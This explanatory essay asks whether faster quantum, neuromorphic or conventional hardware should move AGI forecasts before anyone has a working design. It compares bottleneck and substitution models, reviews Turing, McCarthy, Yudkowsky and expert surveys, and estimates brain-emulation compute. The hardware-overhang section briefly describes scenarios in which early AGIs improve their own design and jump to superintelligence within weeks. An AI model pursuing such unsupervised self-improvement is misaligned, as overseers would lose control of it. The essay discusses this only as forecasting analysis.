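# Do hardware advances change AGI timelines before a working design exists?

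## What the question asks and how hardware and design combine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a human can. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given at best as probabilities over a range of years but often as a single date. Researchers have based timelines on computing hardware since the 1980s because hardware is easier to forecast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats the growth of computing power as the tractable part of the problem. Forecasting how computing power turns into ability is harder, especially if nobody yet knows how to build AGI.

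The question arises whenever a laboratory announces a much larger machine. IBM (2026) announced in November that in 2027 it would link two quantum processors into a system of more than 1,000 qubits; its current processor has 120. Live Science's *Japan switches on its first full-stack room-temperature quantum computer* reports that the team behind Shunkai, a Japanese quantum computer that uses single atoms held in laser beams, hopes to reach 10,000 qubits by March 2031. If such a machine, or an equally enlarged neuromorphic one, arrives while nobody has a design for AGI, a forecaster whose best guess for AGI was 2040 has to decide whether to change that date, and by how much.

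### Terms

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit must be one or the other. For certain problems, this allows algorithms that take far fewer steps than the best ordinary ones. But qubits are fragile, and Live Science puts their error rate at roughly one in a thousand.

A neuromorphic machine is made of chips that imitate neurons, usually by keeping memory beside computation and working only when signals arrive. Its main appeal is energy efficiency, since conventional chips use much of their energy moving data between memory and processor.

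Compute means the amount of calculation available or used. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) puts the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10²³ FLOP. A machine running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take a little over a day to do that many operations.

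A working design is a method specified well enough that following it, with sufficient compute and data, would produce AGI. Some people think today's AI already provides one, but the question assumes it does not. The compute requirement is the amount of compute needed to build or run AGI, and it depends on how much the builders know. "Algorithmic progress" means finding better methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of using hardware to predict when AGI will arrive, lists three factors in its timing: the supply of compute, the state of knowledge, and how the compute requirement depends on that knowledge.

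Authors also differ in how strictly they define AGI, which shifts their dates regardless of hardware. Genewein and colleagues mean a system with roughly median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses a stricter definition, AI that could readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority.

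### The bottleneck model: AGI waits for whichever comes last

The simplest way to combine hardware and design is to say that AGI needs both, so that it arrives at the later of two dates:

arrival = the later of (the date hardware suffices, the date someone has a working design)

If hardware will suffice in 10 years and the design will take 20, AGI is 20 years off, and getting the hardware next year wouldn't change that. If instead the hardware takes 20 years and the design 10, AGI is still 20 years off, but a new kind of machine that cuts the hardware wait to 12 years brings it 8 years closer. Cutting the hardware wait to 5 years would save only 10 years, because the design would still take 10.

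The forecaster does not know which of these worlds she lives in. If she gives a 30% chance to the one where hardware comes last, the new machine saves an expected 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 years. Her median does not move, because in the other 70% of cases AGI still arrives in 20 years. But the early end of her distribution now includes a 30% chance of AGI in 12 years. If she published only her median, she would correctly report no change, and her readers would not learn that early AGI had become more likely.

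The timeline in this model therefore depends on whether hardware or design comes last, and people have argued both ways. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that hardware will. Even if every algorithmic and data problem were solved, machines would still have to be cheap enough to train human-scale systems for many tasks and then run them for many billions of hours, which would take an improvement of about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This is a high bar, because an AGI too expensive to use widely would not count.

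An old survey supports the view that the design will come last. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, asked 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference how $100 billion a year of funding would change their predicted dates. Most did not expect a large effect. Many thought progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and money does not reliably produce those, although it does buy machines. The group was small and included six PhD students. Their judgement also looks worse now, since Alexander attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 to the construction of giant data centres, the kind of spending they doubted would help much.

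When the design comes last, extra hardware increases the compute available when AGI arrives but doesn't change the date. The result is called a hardware overhang, a state in which far more compute exists than a design will need once it is found. In the example with hardware ready in 10 years and the design in 20, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the decade of waiting leaves nearly 10,000 times the compute that AGI needs. A hundredfold better machine would raise that to nearly a million times. Its owners could use the surplus to run many copies of the AGI, or faster or larger versions. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) argues that someone pessimistic about software should therefore expect AGI to come late and its effects to come abruptly, while someone optimistic about software should expect an earlier and more gradual change, limited by the supply of machines.

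The weak point of the bottleneck model is that it treats the hardware and design dates as independent. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes an argument, made in various forms by several AI researchers and commentators, that the design date depends on the hardware date. According to this argument, once processing power beyond that of the human brain is inexpensive, somebody will probably develop the software within two decades. If hardware takes 10 years and the design follows 20 years later, AGI is 30 years away, and getting the hardware 8 years sooner brings AGI 8 years sooner.

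Sandberg reports that critics usually attack this step. He read the record up to 2010 as showing that better hardware helped in chess, text processing, computer vision and some other areas, but that in many domains the link was weak. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that each invention AI needed depended on the one before it, so 10,000 people working for one year could not match 1,000 working for ten. That is a reason to keep the dates mostly separate, though the evidence predates very large neural networks.

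### The substitution model: hardware and ideas trade off

A design can arrive gradually. In the substitution model, some known method would already produce AGI if run on an absurdly large amount of compute. Better knowledge steadily reduces the amount needed, while better hardware increases the amount available. A developer can therefore make up for poor methods with more machines, or for a lack of machines with better methods.

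Davidson's framework measures progress in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. In his illustration, one FLOP used with 2025 software may be worth ten used with 2020 software. Better hardware and better algorithms therefore both increase the same quantity.

The arithmetic is short. Call the gap the compute requirement at today's level of knowledge divided by the compute available today. Each year hardware growth multiplies the compute available, and algorithmic progress divides the requirement. AGI arrives when the two factors, compounded year after year, have used up the gap, and solving for the number of years gives:

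years left = log(gap) / (log(yearly hardware growth) + log(yearly algorithmic gain))

If hardware improves by a factor of 2.5 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. These rates are illustrative, and somewhat below the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate. In orders of magnitude, hardware contributes about 0.40 a year and algorithms about 0.48, so the gap shrinks by roughly 0.875 orders a year. A millionfold gap is six orders, so it would close in about 6.9 years.

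If a laboratory produces a one-time hundredfold gain in hardware and growth then continues as before, the gap shrinks by two orders of magnitude, which saves 2 / 0.875, or about 2.3 years. This saving doesn't depend on the size of the gap. A forecaster who thinks the gap is a million and one who thinks it is a trillion disagree by almost seven years about when AGI arrives, but they should move their dates by the same amount.

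| Gap today | Years left | Years left after a one-time hundredfold hardware gain | Years left if yearly hardware growth rises from 2.5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 6.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| A trillion | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.2 |

The last column shows that the result does not extend to a lasting increase in the growth rate. Such an increase saves more time when the gap is larger, because the faster growth has longer to accumulate. Doubling the yearly hardware factor saves 1.8 years on a gap of a million and 3.5 years on a gap of a trillion. Published forecasts also shift by years when the assumed rates change. Davidson used the same distribution of compute requirements as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, but his median was 2043 instead of 2053, mainly because he assumed more spending on the largest training runs and assumed that AI would speed up its own development. Alexander describes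 a later recalculation with faster growth that gave 2030.

Constant rates are a simplification too. Davidson focuses on the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this takes four orders of magnitude of effective compute. At half an order of magnitude a year, the average he gets from human investment alone, the period would last eight years. His fuller simulation gives about five, because AI does a growing share of the research, which speeds up progress. He also notes that researchers need compute for experiments, so a compute shortage can slow algorithmic progress. If that effect is large, a hardware gain raises the algorithmic factor as well as the compute supply, and 2.3 years is too low.

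### What a new machine is worth to a forecast

A forecaster using the substitution model needs the compute requirement to name a date, and nobody has measured it. She can still estimate how far a one-time hardware gain shifts the date if she knows the growth rates and whether hardware and ideas actually substitute for each other.

If hardware and design cannot substitute for each other (the bottleneck model), the same hundredfold gain brings the hardware date forward by about five years, assuming hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and the requirement is fixed. AGI comes five years sooner if hardware would otherwise have arrived at least five years after the design, and no sooner if the design would have arrived last. If the first case has a 30% chance, the expected saving is 1.5 years, less than the 2.3 years in the substitution model. Once that chance passes about 45%, the expected saving is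 larger in the bottleneck model, because algorithmic progress no longer makes up for part of the missing hardware.

Davidson acknowledges that substitution is an assumption. His framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment with it, and that later algorithmic progress reduces that amount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, objects that models of this kind assume, without demonstrating, that brain-equivalent compute leads to AGI. In *GATE*, an economic model that also uses effective compute, Epoch AI (2025) acknowledges a related limit: the concept reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses how an improvement may help more at one scale of computation than at another. It is also hard to represent an idea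 that makes something possible for the first time as a reduction in the compute required.

Forecasters can include this doubt in their forecasts. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post introducing Davidson's model, explains that the distribution over compute requirements may assign some probability to "no amount would be enough". In that case, today's methods fail at any scale and AGI does not arrive until someone has a new idea, as in the bottleneck model when the design comes last. A forecaster who gives this case a 40% probability and trusts the formula for the rest should expect the hundredfold gain to save about 1.4 years.

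All of these calculations need a factor by which useful compute increases, and announcements of new machines seldom give one. IBM reports speedups of up to 19-fold for its current quantum processor over its earlier ones, but that comparison doesn't measure the cost of training an AI system. A qubit count can't be converted into FLOP/s either. If a machine does none of the computing needed to build or run AGI faster or more cheaply than existing computers, its factor is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the date doesn't change in either model.

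There are three positions on this question. Some hold that hardware's effect on timelines cannot be judged before a design exists, because nobody knows how much compute an unknown method will use. Others hold that the brain already supplies a design and that computing power limits our ability to copy it, so better machines bring AGI closer. A third group expects that enough computing power will produce the design through search or learning on a scale large enough to replace human insight.

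## The view that hardware cannot be judged before a design exists

According to a long tradition in AI research, a lack of understanding is holding up AGI. Until someone has the missing ideas, nobody can say whether AGI will need a small computer or an enormous one, so news of a faster machine doesn't help forecasters.

### The program as the missing part

The British mathematician Alan Turing took a version of this position when only a handful of electronic computers existed. Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person by questioning both. He thought the problem of getting a computer to play it well was "mainly one of programming".

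Turing estimated the hardware needed before setting the question aside. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of it. He said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ digits, half the capacity he gave for the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000, but he considered 10⁷ practicable with existing techniques. He was even less worried about speed, because the computer parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves.

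The program still had to be written. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so 60 people working at his rate for fifty years would produce about 10⁹ digits. He believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questioning. So he did think that someone could estimate the hardware and name a year without having the program. But he expected the machines to be adequate and the fifty years to be spent on programming.

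John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave his opinion in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough", meaning those of about 1977, if only people knew how to program them. He acknowledged that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

McCarthy argued that when a computer needs a huge amount of calculation to match a person at some task, its programmers have not understood the mental mechanisms that make the task manageable for people. Human chess players divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts interact. Chess programs analysed the position as a whole and made up for the missing mechanism with more calculation, many millions of times more in the case of IBM's Deep Blue. Go programs were still very bad in 2007, and McCarthy suspected the same gap, because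 Go players also have to divide the board into parts. He wrote that most AI researchers believed human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and that therefore nobody could predict when it would come.

AlphaGo's win in 2016 was a test of McCarthy's diagnosis. The Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players by combining search with neural networks that had learned from millions of positions. This took new ideas, as McCarthy expected, but nobody programmed in the mechanism he described, and AlphaGo used far more computation than the programs of 2007. A defender of McCarthy can answer that needing so much computation again shows how little the designers understood about Go. That may be right, but it would mean that people with enough computing power can build a program that beats human experts at a task the builders don't understand.

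McCarthy's remark about old computers concerns the least compute that an ideal program would need. A timeline depends on how much the first successful program will need, which could be far more, because the people who write it may understand very little about intelligence. AGI could therefore be possible in principle on a 1977 machine, yet not be built until the machines of 2040 are available.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

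Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, built this gap between the ideal program and the first one into a general argument against hardware-based dates. He wrote it as a dialogue with imagined versions of other forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected human-level AI for about 2010. In symbols, his three factors are C(t), the compute available in year t; K(t), what people know about building minds in that year; and R(K), the compute required by builders who know K. AGI becomes possible in the first year in which

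C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters have a good graph of C. They have no agreed way to measure K, let alone project it, and they know almost nothing about R. Yudkowsky accepts that C rises and that R falls as knowledge accumulates, so the two lines should cross eventually. He therefore thinks it is safe to predict that AGI will arrive at some point, but not to predict when.

Even when hardware growth is known perfectly, the forecast in the earlier example depends heavily on the two unknown factors. With a millionfold gap, compute growing 2.5-fold a year, and new knowledge cutting the requirement threefold a year, AGI was 6.9 years away. If compute grows at the same rate but knowledge cuts the requirement by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the wait is 12.6 years. If the gap is also a trillionfold instead of a millionfold, the wait is 25 years.

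Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it would show only that the danger was growing. Nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows today's minimum.

Yudkowsky objects to estimating R from the brain, which is the obvious reference because it is a working general intelligence. He argues that the same reasoning would let us predict AGI's arrival from the brain's power use, about 20 watts. Nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He expects AGIs and brains to use computation in equally different ways, and thinks comparing their computation looks reasonable only because we don't yet know the details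 of either.

His most concrete evidence comes from the Netflix Prize, a contest launched in 2006 to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. An engineer today would consider training one much larger model instead, but at the time wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work. Because researchers had no standard way to get better results from far more compute, a computer a hundred times faster would have been of little use to them. It would have become very useful a few years later with deep learning, which most of the field did not foresee.

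### Why a mind might need less compute than a brain

Yudkowsky is nevertheless confident that, with enough knowledge, R falls below the compute that the human brain uses. One reason is that brains are slow and parallel. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person perceives in half a second must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A fast processor can imitate 1,000 parallel operations by doing them one after another, but 1,000 slow processors can't in general imitate 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. A designer who can use long chains of fast steps therefore has options that evolution lacked, and some of them should need less compute.

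He makes a similar point about precision. Neurons are noisy, so an exact 16-bit addition would take more synapses than it takes transistors, but exact hardware can imitate noisy hardware fairly easily.

His remaining reason is that evolution is unlikely to have found the best program. He estimates that the brain's computation uses around half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. The brain's methods for general intelligence are far younger than neurons, so he expects them to be less refined.

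*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes the energy figure and argues that brains are close to the best possible thermodynamic efficiency for machines of their kind. If so, Yudkowsky's example of evolution's poor work on the brain fails. But a brain could spend the least possible energy on each operation and still do a thousand times more operations than a better program would. The arguments from sequence and precision bear more directly on the number of operations, but they don't include an estimate of the saving.

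None of this establishes how much compute the first AGI will use. Yudkowsky himself says its builders might use more or less than a brain does, but he refuses to treat the two as equally likely, which would make the brain's figure a midpoint.

### Irrelevant, uncertain, or merely undatable

Some people conclude from this argument that hardware is irrelevant to timelines, others that it matters by an unknown amount, and others that it cannot supply a date. All three conclusions face the objection that someone who doesn't know a quantity should put a probability distribution on it instead of declining to answer.

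The objection defeats the claim that hardware is irrelevant. To defend that claim, a forecaster must be sure that the design will come last and that extra compute can't make up for missing ideas. Both are confident statements about a design that nobody has. If she allows even a 5% chance that hardware is the constraint, a machine that brings the hardware date forward by five years brings AGI forward by an expected three months, which is very little but not zero. McCarthy comes close to the claim when he calls the computers of 1977 fast enough, yet his account of chess describes programmers replacing understanding with computation. Yudkowsky doesn't make the claim, since compute is one of his three factors.

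The effect of a hardware advance is unknown before a design exists, but it has limits. In the bottleneck model, a one-time hundredfold gain saves up to about five years if hardware is the last requirement to be met, and nothing if the design is. In the substitution model, the saving falls between these limits. If new knowledge reduces the compute required tenfold a year, the gain saves about 1.4 years, because better methods would soon have closed the same gap. A forecaster who knows nothing about the design can therefore say that the saving lies between zero and about five years. The upper limit fails only if the extra compute also speeds up the discovery of ideas.

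This calculation assumes that the new machine makes every kind of calculation a hundred times cheaper, but a quantum computer has an advantage only on certain problems. Without a design, nobody can say how much of an AGI's computation would involve those problems, so the gain could be anywhere from zero to very large. The tradition from Turing to Yudkowsky therefore has a stronger case against forecasts based on specialised machines than against forecasts based on faster general-purpose computers.

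The best-supported part of this view is the claim that hardware does not show when AGI will arrive. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has pointed out that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which architecture will do the computing. Yudkowsky would agree, and he compares forecasting from hardware to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers who estimate the brain's compute can be just as cautious about dates. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He warned that the software might be very hard to create and that having the hardware did not mean such AI would come soon.

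### Whether ignorance calls for a distribution

A forecaster can still try to estimate a date by assigning probabilities to the possible values of R, the compute AGI requires. Suppose she thinks some known method would produce AGI with enough compute, and she spreads her probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude above today's largest training runs. A machine a hundred times better would cover two of those 20 orders, so she would give it a 10% chance of making AGI feasible immediately.

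The result depends on the width of the range. The chance falls to 5% if she spreads the same probability over 40 orders of magnitude, and rises to 20% if she spreads it over 10. She has no evidence for one width over another, so the 10% reflects her choice of range more than anything about AI.

Yudkowsky makes this point to a character in his dialogue who thinks that anyone unsure of their own timeline should move towards a wider distribution with a median about 30 years away. He asks the character to consider a much wider distribution, with a median 50,000 years away. It is far more uncertain by the mathematical measure, yet it implies roughly a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive within 1,000 years, which almost anyone would call overconfident. A wider distribution therefore isn't necessarily more modest, and no distribution over dates is neutral enough to be everyone's default.

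He also argues that error bars can't fix a bad initial guess. If somebody guessed the IQ needed to destroy the world, then averaged over many ways the guess could be wrong, the answer would still rest on an invented number. He makes the same criticism of Bio Anchors, the 2020 forecast with a median around 2050. He thinks its careful treatment of uncertainty did harm because it made readers trust a figure more when its authors should have discarded it.

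Yudkowsky accepts that people who make plans act as if they had assigned probabilities, but says they should treat these probabilities as intuitions about a very hard problem and not expect them to be good. He advises adopting plans that work with at most two years' warning, or with none.

That advice makes his position less agnostic than it first appears, because somebody who prepares for AGI on short notice already thinks it has a substantial chance of arriving in the next few years. He admits that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. His imagined opponents ask how he can know that the 2050 estimate is too late if it contains no information. He grants that the objection has some merit, but replies that the method tells us very little and that he expects AGI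 sooner for separate reasons.

Events have so far supported the second criticism better than the first. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But Alexander also finds that the report was mostly right about the assumptions its contemporaries challenged, especially the gains from making models larger. Yudkowsky had suspected that the GPT architecture of the time, scaled up to the size the report gave for a human brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have changed their training methods since then, so his exact guess remains untested. Still, a forecaster who followed the hardware in 2020 would have learned more about the next six years than his argument implies.

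### How many researchers agreed

Surveys from before the boom in large language models show that many specialists thought AGI research lacked ideas more than hardware, but this isn't evidence that they thought it was impossible to estimate when AGI would arrive.

Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference, who doubted that $100 billion a year in funding would help much. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that imagining the money moved their predictions by only a few years. Some forms said $1 billion by mistake, which may have made the effect look smaller. Several participants even expected massive funding to slow progress, since scholars would turn to money and administration. Some pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, a well-funded effort to build a new kind of computer for AI that followed a single approach and failed. As Goertzel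 and colleagues observe, the participants stood to gain from more funding, so they were probably sincere.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts were sceptical of massive funding, especially if it went to relatively few approaches. A majority favoured designs that integrate many techniques. Most of the experts expected human-level AI within the coming decades, and the group's median gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. AI Impacts warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic than the field as a whole. The experts evidently thought that AGI depended on ideas, but unlike McCarthy they were willing to predict when those ideas would come.

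Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a larger and more varied group in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people and received 170 replies. They contacted participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI authors. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could select any number of approaches.

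| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several cognitive abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

More than a third of respondents chose faster hardware, so the belief that hardware is irrelevant was far from universal. But more chose cognitive science, and nearly a third expected still-unknown methods to be among the main contributors. Respondents could choose several options, so someone who chose hardware may also have thought the field lacked basic ideas. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, which suggests that those who chose hardware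 did not expect AI noticeably sooner than the rest.

The poll had no option for McCarthy's own answer, that nobody can know. For each level of probability, respondents had to choose a year or tick "never". Only 4.1% ticked "never" for the 50% level, where the median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the highly cited authors. Many of the people who expected unknown methods to matter must therefore have given a year, though their only alternative was "never".

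The evidence is thin, but few researchers in this period seem to have thought that AGI would require a quantum computer. Goertzel and colleagues asked their participants about this, but their summary of the results doesn't give the answers. In a Future of Humanity Institute survey at a 2011 conference in Oxford, one respondent named large-scale quantum computing as a milestone on the way to human-level AI, along with extremely cheap conventional computers and toddler-level intelligence. Other respondents named abilities or discoveries, such as agreement that scientists understood the brain's core algorithms. The person who started *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI*, a forum discussion, had heard the idea only from interested amateurs, never from an academic. Most of those who replied were sceptical too.

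### What happens to the hardware in the meantime

If the design comes last, the size of the hardware overhang determines how many AGIs can run soon after the first and at what price, because copying a program costs almost nothing.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described several paths that could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from human-level AI to far more capable AI. One path is through an overhang, where there is enough spare compute for the first AGIs to form a research workforce of thousands or millions and work on improving their own design. Shulman and Sandberg examined this case, in which software is the last requirement for AGI to be met.

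Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how the brain's algorithms might inform AI safety, offers a recent and extreme version of this view. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), he argues that large language models will plateau, and he expects the decisive advance to come from a different design that works more like the brain. He thinks getting from a rudimentary version of that design to superintelligence would take about 30 person-years of research, which a team of 60 could do in six months.

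Byrnes makes the hardware side of his case in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He takes the brain's computation as an upper limit on what an AGI needs. He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals pass through the brain's synapses each second and allows about one operation for each, which gives an upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that he calls very conservative. A single high-end gaming graphics card can do roughly that much. For memory, he estimates that what a person has learned would fit into 100 billion bits or fewer, even though the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. He concludes that one such card would probably be plenty for an AGI that thinks at human speed.

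The size of the overhang depends heavily on this figure. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs around 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It could run 4,000 AGIs at human speed if Byrnes is right, or 400 at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought there was a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be required. At that level, a single AGI would need 2,500 Fugakus, which would cost $2.5 trillion. Anyone with a copy of the program could run it at home if the low estimate is right, but at most a few governments could run it if the requirement is as high as 10²¹ FLOP/s.

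This is a problem for people who say that nobody can know the compute requirement and also warn of a large overhang. They can consistently predict some overhang, because if the design comes last, enough compute will already exist when it arrives. But to predict a thousandfold surplus, they need an estimate of the requirement, which they say is impossible. Byrnes avoids this inconsistency by estimating the requirement from the brain, the step that Yudkowsky rejects.

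Other critics dispute the estimate. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that signals in the brain are sparse, with only a small share of the connections active at any moment, while graphics chips are built for dense arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. A chip that matches the brain's operation count on paper might therefore run a brain-like network much more slowly than the brain does.

An AGI also has to learn before it is useful. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that 30 years of human experience takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP of computation. The lower figure is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so many organisations could afford it, but a single gaming card would need about 30 years. Thousands of cards could do it faster if the learning can be split between them. The developers would also need many failed attempts before one worked, and each could use as much computation as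 the successful one. A design that runs on a single card could therefore have come from a laboratory with a large data centre.

A more basic objection is that the first AGI will probably use computing power inefficiently. Byrnes's post mentions the argument that the earliest human-level systems will be barely human-level on the world's largest computing clusters, and that this matters more than how efficient they become later. Developers with huge clusters can make a crude method work before anyone finds a more efficient one. The first system would then use all the available hardware, leaving no surplus when AGI arrives. The surplus would appear afterwards, as researchers reduce the computing power the method needs, so other people would have some time to react.

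Chip prices would also make AGI spread more slowly than the technical requirement implies. If a $2,000 graphics card could do the work of an engineer, buyers would bid up its price until it reflected the value of that work, and the price would stay high until factories could produce many more cards. This slowdown might not last long, since a few more months of research could make the AGI on each card considerably more capable at the same cost.

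How abrupt the change would be depends mostly on whether researchers find the design all at once or in pieces. If they find it in pieces, each partial improvement makes new uses of compute worthwhile, and companies put the spare hardware to use. A sudden jump requires a method that does little until its last component is in place. Byrnes expects something of this kind because he thinks today's methods will stall and a different one will replace them. Someone who expects today's methods to keep improving until they reach AGI has much less reason to expect a large overhang, and more reason to treat computing power as a constraint on when AGI arrives.

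## The view that computing power is what limits copying the brain

Engineers don't need to invent a design for general intelligence if they can copy one that already works. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a model of it that is accurate enough to behave as the brain does. A good enough emulation of a human brain would be AGI, because it could do the same intellectual work as the original. Someone who expects AGI to come from emulation can agree with McCarthy that researchers lack the basic ideas and still count a faster computer as progress.

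### Copying a brain without a theory of intelligence

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) laid out the plan in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and computing experts. They argue that people can learn how the parts of a brain connect and respond to signals without learning why the arrangement produces intelligence. An emulation needs a list of the parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If the list and the rules are right, the model should think as the original does, even if its builders can't explain how. Similarly, programmers can make a new computer imitate an old one and run its programs correctly without knowing what those programs are for.

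The work has three steps. In scanning, technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them through a microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images would need to resolve details of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. In translation, software traces each neuron through the slices, finds its synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other) and estimates from the images how each cell and synapse behaves. In simulation, a computer runs the resulting model with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the body and surroundings to need a small fraction of the total compute.

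The plan for copying the brain is close to a working design. It specifies each step and doesn't require anyone to discover the principles of thought. It leaves open how much biology the model must include. Someone imitating a computer can track its bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain also has some level below which the details stop mattering, a property they call scale separation. They accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

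In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought the level of detail needed was somewhere between modelling the firing of whole neurons and modelling the chemistry inside them. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states of individual proteins. The amount of compute needed varies enormously with the level chosen.

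### What each level of detail costs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for running a human brain in real time for most of these levels. They then projected the earliest year suitable processors would exist, using the trend in supercomputers and, separately, the slower trend in ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
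|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| The above, plus small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 | 2087 |
| The above, plus proteins | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 | 2093 |
| The above, plus where groups of proteins sit in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 | 2119 |
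| Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

The second row shows how such an estimate works. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ connections each, or 10¹⁵ connections. A simple program updates every connection a thousand times a second and spends ten operations on each update:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10 = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Their table gives 10¹⁸, so they seem to have dropped a factor of ten. They warn that the figures are rough, and a factor of ten moves the supercomputer date by less than four years.

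How the programmer writes the simulation matters more. Little changes at a connection until a signal reaches it. If the average neuron fires once a second and the program updates a connection only when a signal arrives, the requirement falls to 10¹⁵ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At ten firings a second, it is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This program simulates the same biology with a hundred to a thousand times less compute.

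The next row down adds much more to the computing requirement. Parts of a neuron's branching structure can be at different voltages, so a detailed model divides each neuron into compartments. Simulating 10¹⁵ compartments at 10⁴ steps a second, with a thousand operations per compartment at each step, takes 10²² FLOP/s. The requirement grows by 28 orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom.

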